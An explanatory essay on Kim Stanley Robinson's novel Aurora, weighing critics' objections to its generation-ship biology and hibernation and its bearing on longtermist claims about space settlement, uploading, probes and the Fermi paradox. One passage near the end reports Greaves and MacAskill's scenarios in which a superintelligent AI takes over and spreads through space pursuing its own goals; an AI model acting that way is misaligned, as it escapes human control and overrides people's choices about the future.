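The biological errors do count against the novel's pessimism. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold. Baxter and colleagues ask where those other proteins would come from on a moon with no other life, and why human proteins would happen to match the prion. Miller thinks that alien organisms are as likely to find Earth life indigestible as to destroy it. When the International Business Times asked Robinson whether the settlers could have overcome the prion, he replied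 that nobody can sterilise a planet. That may be true, but it assumes that the planet's life is poisonous to humans. Nobody has examined an alien organism, so we don't know how often a planet with life would be deadly.

The critics also grant Robinson a good deal. They think the ship is big enough to support its crew, and that 2,000 people are enough to found a healthy population, since they guess the minimum is about 1,000. They find the fusion engine generally credible. Their biggest concession is that Robinson portrays the troubles of a small closed ecological system "very well", including the loss of trace elements through unexpected chemical reactions, and that these troubles may prove more daunting than propulsion. Their objection to the wolves doesn't weaken this point, because a ship without wolves could have all the other problems.

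Devi's exhaustion is one of the more realistic things in the book, because engineers who take such ships seriously also expect constant repairs. Hein, Smith and colleagues (2020) conclude in *World ships* that the crew would need a maintenance system able to find and fix several faulty components every second.

### The trouble with hibernation

The freezing method works, and Baxter and colleagues say that this undermines most of what Robinson wants to show about the difficulty of the voyage. If the colonists had waited a few centuries for the technology, they could have slept all the way.

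Frozen passengers don't eat, so they don't need farms or a sealed ecology that lasts for centuries. They don't have children on the way, so nobody has to control births, and the people who arrive are the ones who volunteered. A ship of sleepers could also be much smaller. It would still need reliable machinery and heavy shielding, because frozen cells can't repair radiation damage. The passengers would still need somewhere to live when they woke up, but finding it would be easier if they could stay frozen while machines prepared a planet. Alex Tolley proposed roughly this plan in the comments under Johnson's review.

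Earlier in the same discussion, Tolley had said that cold sleep makes much of the thinking about the outward voyage obsolete. Johnson replied that Tolley was assuming technology will eventually solve every problem, the habit of mind Robinson is attacking. That is a fair warning about the real world, where nobody has ever frozen and revived a person. But it doesn't defend the novel, because Robinson himself gave his characters cold sleep. He has said that no future technology he believes in can solve some of the problems in *Aurora*. Either he believes in cold sleep, and several of those problems have a possible solution, or he doesn't, and he brought his characters home by a method he considers impossible.

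Generation ships may not be the best way to carry people to the stars. Hein and colleagues don't expect them to be affordable before 2300, and say a cheaper method might make them obsolete before anyone builds one. Proving that generation ships fail wouldn't rule out cheaper methods.

### Would the settlers need a planet?

Stephen Ashworth, in an essay reprinted in *Aurora critiques*, accuses Robinson of attacking a straw man. Robinson assumes the travellers must leave Earth and find another planet like it. Ashworth agrees that interstellar travel would be hopeless on those terms, because no one-planet civilisation could afford it. But he thinks people will first spend centuries building thousands of colonies around the solar system, many of them space habitats, which are rotating structures where people live permanently. He compares Robinson to imaginary Wright brothers who, in 1904, rate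 the chances of transatlantic flight as very poor because they judge it by their own aeroplane.

People who had grown up in space habitats wouldn't need an Earthlike planet at the other end. They could mine an asteroid belt or small moons and build more habitats. They could also choose a nearer star. Alpha Centauri is 37% as far away as Tau Ceti, so at 2% of light speed the trip would take about 220 years instead of 600. Ashworth estimates that a ship for about a thousand people, with a mass of a million tonnes before fuel, would need as much energy as the world now uses in almost 200 years. He imagines a solar economy up to a million times larger than today's, which at that upper limit would use the same amount in under two hours.

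If Ashworth is right about the habitats, Robinson's dilemma of arrival disappears, because the travellers can leave living worlds alone and don't have to terraform dead ones. But his argument assumes that people can keep a closed ecology stable for centuries, which Robinson denies. Even if the thousands of colonies prospered for a thousand years, they wouldn't by themselves show that a habitat could survive alone between the stars, because a habitat in the asteroid belt can import phosphorus when it runs short and send its people away if the crops fail.

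The colonies would make it much easier to find out, though. If a thousand of them agreed to run sealed, together they would build up 4,800 years of experience, the amount calculated earlier for a convincing test, in about five years. They would still need longer trials to discover faults that take decades to appear. Ashworth accepts that the preparation would take centuries and depend on a prosperous, sustainable Earth. He even thinks Robinson underestimates how much there is to do.

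In Boing Boing's *What Will Sink Our Generation Ships?*, the novelist Kameron Hurley complains that Robinson never considers that people might alter their own bodies and minds to suit the journey. She also imagines living ships that can heal and reproduce. A living ship would still have to keep its ecology going for centuries, just as a metal one would. Altered people might have an easier time, but nobody can say how much easier.

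### What one invented failure can show

Cory Doctorow, who reviewed *Aurora* for Boing Boing and called it the best book he read in 2015, agrees that Robinson contrived the crisis. But he says the easy times other science fiction writers gave their colonists were "every bit as contrived". Readers had read about so many successful colonies that they hardly noticed success was an assumption.

He is right about that, and it's a good defence of the novel as a contribution to science fiction. But a story contrived to end in failure is no better as evidence about starships than the earlier stories contrived to end in success.

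Robinson told Nadis that a story about the future can be a thought experiment, "a kind of if-then statement". *Aurora* works fairly well as one. It shows how one problem could lead to another: a shortage of one element weakens the crops, hungry people quarrel over what to do, and a ship meant to make one trip has to make two. An engineer studying the parts separately might not think of that sequence. Some of the links are weak, especially the germ and the braking, but the shortages and the quarrels don't depend on them.

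The novel can't show how likely the sequence is, and its detail may make the sequence seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about the same break preceded by a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion made a better story, and the second group gave higher estimates, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break of any kind. A novel several hundred pages long contains many such extra events, whether its colonists fail or succeed.

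Even a real failure would be limited evidence against interstellar settlement. Suppose someone has no idea how often such voyages succeed, and so treats every success rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. After watching one ship fail, they should still give the next ship a one in three chance, by Laplace's rule of succession. The failure in *Aurora* is fictional, so it should change their estimate only if Robinson has pointed out a real obstacle they had overlooked.

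## Does the argument defeat the claim that most future value lies in space?

The chance of settling other stars matters a great deal to longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger view, that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Their main reason is that almost everyone who will ever live may be still to come. Settling the galaxy would enormously increase the number of future people, so many longtermists believe that most of the future's value lies in space.

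### What a second of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known estimate of how many future lives depend on settling space. Bostrom points out that stars are shining on empty space when an advanced civilisation could be using their energy to support people with worthwhile lives. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

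The figure for simulated people is far higher. Bostrom assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives.

Bostrom thinks safety matters far more than speed, even though the cost of delay looks like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, whereas never settling would lose everything. If the resources will last a billion years, raising the chance of getting them by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for this permanent loss, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, although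 Bostrom's paper used it for the cost of delay.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting it as a loss when people who could have existed never do. He says that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, has more reason to want speed, because some people alive today might otherwise die before they could benefit.

### Earth, the solar system and the galaxy

Greaves and MacAskill compare several possible futures, using rough figures from Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?*:

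| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar system, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Their claim that there are "no known obstacles to the viability of space settlement" is too strong. Even Baxter and colleagues take the difficulties of a small closed ecology seriously. It would be fairer to say that nobody has shown settlement to be impossible.

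The table's solar system rows don't require starships. If people could live in habitats around the Sun and use most of its light, the figure is 10²⁷ lives, vastly more than Earth could support even in a billion years. Even if Robinson is right about Tau Ceti, then, most of the future's potential value could still lie off the Earth. To rule that out, he would have to show that people can't live permanently anywhere else in the solar system, and he has been much less sure of that.

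Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism would be much weaker if everyone stayed on Earth, but it might survive. They use malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, as a benchmark for ways of helping the far future. They estimate that if only 10¹⁴ lives are to come, $100 spent on preventing pandemics would save 0.02 lives in expectation, and $100 spent on detecting asteroids would save far fewer. Only work on the safety of artificial intelligence clearly beats the nets, at 100 lives per $100, and they admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for that estimate.

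### Who has used the novel against expansion?

Few people seem to have cited *Aurora* against longtermism. In his review of the novel, Doctorow calls the assumption that colonies succeed "a militant position about the universe's willingness to be colonized". He was discussing other novels, not longtermism, though longtermists make much the same assumption. The philosopher Roman Krznaric, who advocates long-term thinking, even told Five Books that he considers Robinson the greatest contemporary long-term thinker in science fiction.

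Robinson's clearest link to this debate is his endorsement of *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which the science writer Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future. In a blurb on HBG Library's page for the book, Robinson calls some of these ideas "foolish enough to distort our current reality". Becker's argument about Mars is similar to Robinson's. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Becker thinks the planet's cold, low gravity and lack of oxygen and water mean that fixing Earth will always be the better option.

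Becker also calculates that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, people will need the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years and that of every star in the Milky Way a bit more than a millennium later (Undark, 2025). This is a good argument against endless growth, but it doesn't count against the table, because a population that reached a fixed size and stayed there for a billion years would still produce an enormous number of lives.

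Other critics object mainly to the goal. *Silicon Valley's sci-fi dreams of colonizing Mars* (Cockerell 2024) quotes both Kim Stanley Robinson and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, who says the vision is about "subjugating nature and maximizing economic productivity". Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, says in the interview *Manifest Destiny in Space* that it is "a terrible position" to put a trillion hypothetical people ahead of the billions alive now. (Her interviewer, Nathan J. Robinson, is the editor of *Current Affairs*, not the novelist.) She compares longtermism to the promise of saved souls that Europeans used to justify conquest, and she looks for better visions in the fiction of Octavia Butler, N. K. Jemisin and Ursula Le Guin. Rubenstein thinks the dream of expansion does harm whether or not it could come true, so her objection doesn't depend on the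 novelist's biological argument.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion would make catastrophic war more likely. His argument fits badly with the strong version of Robinson's, because expansion can be dangerous only if it is possible. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's position in *A City on Mars* (2023) is closer to Robinson's. They argue that people don't yet know enough about having children in space, running sealed ecologies or avoiding conflict over territory, and should wait until they do.

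### If the odds fall a thousandfold

In the table's first row, humanity lasts only a million years. Robinson hopes for much longer. If people stayed on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion alive at any time and each living for 100 years, there would be ten billion lives in each of ten million centuries, or 10¹⁷ lives.

Now suppose that people could also settle a million other planets, and that each would support as many lives as Earth. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of more than 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of the Milky Way, so this is a modest number. The planets would support 10²³ lives in total. Someone starts out thinking that this has a 10% chance of happening, reads Robinson, and cuts the chance a thousandfold, to 0.01%. The expected number of lives in space is then

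0.0001 × 10²³ = 10¹⁹

which is still 100 times as many as on Earth.

In general, if space could support N times as many lives as Earth, it contributes more to the expected total unless the chance of settlement is below one in N. That threshold is one in a million in this example, and one in 10¹⁹ with the table's figure for biological people in the Milky Way. Robinson admits that he could be mistaken, so he can't be nearly that certain that settlement won't happen. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers how surprised they would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. Anyone who would find the lottery win more surprising should think settlement is more likely than winning the lottery.

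But this kind of reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can offer a reward big enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of vast value decide a choice. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

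A 0.01% chance isn't especially tiny, and people take precautions against smaller risks, but a donor's money has a much smaller chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. If the chance of settlement given survival is 0.01%, the chance that the whole billion leads to a settled galaxy is about one in a billion, and the chance for a $100 share is one in 10¹⁶. It is reasonable to distrust a decision that depends on such a small chance. But if people ignored every chance below some cut-off, they could dismiss one by one many small contributions that add up to something important.

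The example also treats the size of the future as separate from its probability, but founding a million lasting colonies is less likely than founding one. If the probability fell as fast as the number of planets rose, the largest futures would no longer dominate the expected value. It might fall more slowly, because people who had founded one successful colony could repeat their method, but this is guesswork.

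The claim also requires that settlers' lives be good. Robinson's picture of a sickly, oppressed crew bears on this as much as on the odds that settlement succeeds. If settlers could survive and multiply but were usually miserable, a bigger population would be worse, and we should be glad if settlement turned out to be unlikely. Bostrom thinks that any civilisation advanced enough to settle the supercluster could probably make its people's lives at least minimally worth living. It would probably have the technical means, but its rulers could still be cruel.

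### Who would make the journey?

Robinson's biological obstacles apply to travellers who eat, breathe and catch infections, but not to digital minds, which run on computers, or to self-replicating probes, which are uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from material at each star they reach. Greaves and MacAskill argue that digital minds would be easier to sustain on a long voyage and could live in many more environments after arriving.

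Robinson told Nadis that he would be "amazed" to hear anyone claim that people could reach other galaxies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had argued in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that a civilisation could send machines to them. It would dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, then use about six hours of the Sun's output to launch self-replicating probes towards every galaxy within reach. The plan depends on technology that doesn't exist, because nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and radiation damages electronics as well as cells. But it doesn't need a crew, a farm or a breathable planet.

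Robinson makes an exception for machines. He told Nadis that people are nowhere near ready to launch a crewed starship, but added that "the case of a tiny robotic probe is different". In the novel, the ship's AI travels to Tau Ceti and back without needing any of the crops that fail.

If there are two routes to the stars, an argument against one can lower the total chance of settlement by no more than that route's share. Suppose someone gives settlement a 10% chance, split equally between biological people and digital minds. If Robinson persuades them to cut the biological share a thousandfold, from 5% to 0.005%, the total falls only to 5.005%.

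He has doubts about the digital half. He treats uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, as a substitute for heaven. He also doubts the Singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass people. 33rd Square's *Kim Stanley Robinson Discusses Utopia, The Singularity and Transhumanism* (2013) quotes him calling it "a metaphor only", because too many "ifs" would have to come true. In an interview that e-flux excerpted, he says that people will remain "the responsible parties when it comes to history". But according to 33rd Square, he thinks that if machines did start improving themselves, they would probably ignore us and move on. In that case, minds from Earth might well leave for the stars while humans stayed home.

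In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes uploading someone either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, told Nautilus that "you wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you". Her second point matters to someone hoping to escape death, but someone counting good lives would value new people as much as copies. Her first point could be decisive, because if digital minds feel nothing, a galaxy full of them may be worth no more than an empty one. Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories of mind allow for conscious computers, but nobody knows how to check.

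Machines might also settle the stars without anyone's approval. Greaves and MacAskill describe scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over and spreads through space to pursue its own goals. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that people should therefore work out early who may claim resources in space. The obstacles Robinson describes wouldn't prevent any of this. If conscious machines did spread through space, most of the good or bad in the future could lie there even if no human ever left the solar system.

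### Survival before speed

Robinson and Bostrom give similar advice about when to go. Robinson would put off starships until perhaps the year 5000, nearly 3,000 years from now. By Bostrom's lower figure, that delay would mean about 10²⁴ fewer lives. But if reducing the risk of never settling by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, Robinson's wait is worthwhile as long as it reduces that risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. Centuries of practice with sealed habitats could easily do that. *Astronomical Waste* does not support rushing to launch a ship that might fail.

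Robinson and Bostrom would disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Robinson wants a sustainable civilisation for the sake of the people and other living things on Earth, and he puts the climate crisis first. Bostrom wants to prevent anything that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A climate disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would be terrible on either view, but if civilisation recovered within a few centuries, by Bostrom's reasoning it would matter less than even a small increase in the risk of extinction.

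Robinson and those who think most future value lies in space disagree most about what would be lost by staying on Earth. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On that definition, even a billion happy years on Earth would count as a catastrophe if people could have settled the stars and never did. According to Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, people who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as Earth will stay habitable.

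Part of this disagreement is about facts. If settlement is impossible, people lose nothing by staying, and Bostrom could accept that. Robinson's view that the cosmos already has plenty of life and mind offers less comfort if he is right that life can't leave its home planet, because the stars that humans failed to reach would then stay empty of aliens too. Whether that is a loss depends on whether a world is worse for lacking happy people who might have existed, which is an ethical question that evidence about microbes can't settle.

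### Why is the galaxy silent?

One of the novel's characters gives Robinson's answer to the Fermi paradox in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Aurora Quotes*. The character calls the size of the universe "the main reason" for the silence and adds that life can survive only on its home planet "because it evolved to live there". The character thinks any species clever enough to leave will also know that leaving won't work. *Episode 59 Where is Everybody The Aurora Hypothesis is now live* (Stories by Williams, 2023) uses the name "the Aurora Hypothesis" for a version of this idea, that settling other planets is too hard.

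In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), the astronomers Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues tested part of the argument by modelling a galaxy in which settlers can use only some star systems. They named the effect after the novel, in which a moon seems habitable but people cannot settle it. Suppose that only one system in 100 is suitable and that ships can travel no more than ten light-years. Most settlements would at first have no suitable system within range, but the stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second. By the paper's formula, a suitable system would come within range about every 1.4 million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, which is long enough for thousands of such encounters. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that civilisations could readily fill the galaxy.

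A shortage of good planets therefore isn't enough to explain the silence. It would matter more if colonies died out, as Robinson expects. In the same example, settlements that lasted much less than 1.4 million years on average would die out faster than they spread. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modeled settlements with limited lifetimes and found that some regions could stay empty for long periods while others were inhabited, so Earth might have no visitors even in a settled galaxy.

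A larger gap in Robinson's answer is that it doesn't account for probes. The physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler calculated that craft slower than light could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years. Even if every species has to stay on its own planet, a single one could have filled the galaxy with self-replicating machines long ago. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that nobody would build such machines, because they would be dangerous and uncontrollable. Not building them may be wise, but every civilisation would have to hold back for billions of years, and Robinson thinks there are a great many civilisations.

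Probes could also be here unnoticed. Radio searches for aliens have covered very little as well. Jason Wright, one of the paper's co-authors, has compared ruling out aliens on the basis of these searches to checking a small pool's worth of seawater and concluding that the ocean has no dolphins.

If intelligent life is very rare, the lack of any sign of it is no evidence that it can't travel between stars, because there may never have been anyone else to make the trip. If it is as common as Robinson believes, the apparent absence of probes is some evidence that machines can't spread between the stars either, or that civilisations seldom last long enough to send them. That would be a more serious problem for longtermists than failing crops on a generation ship, because it would apply to digital minds too.
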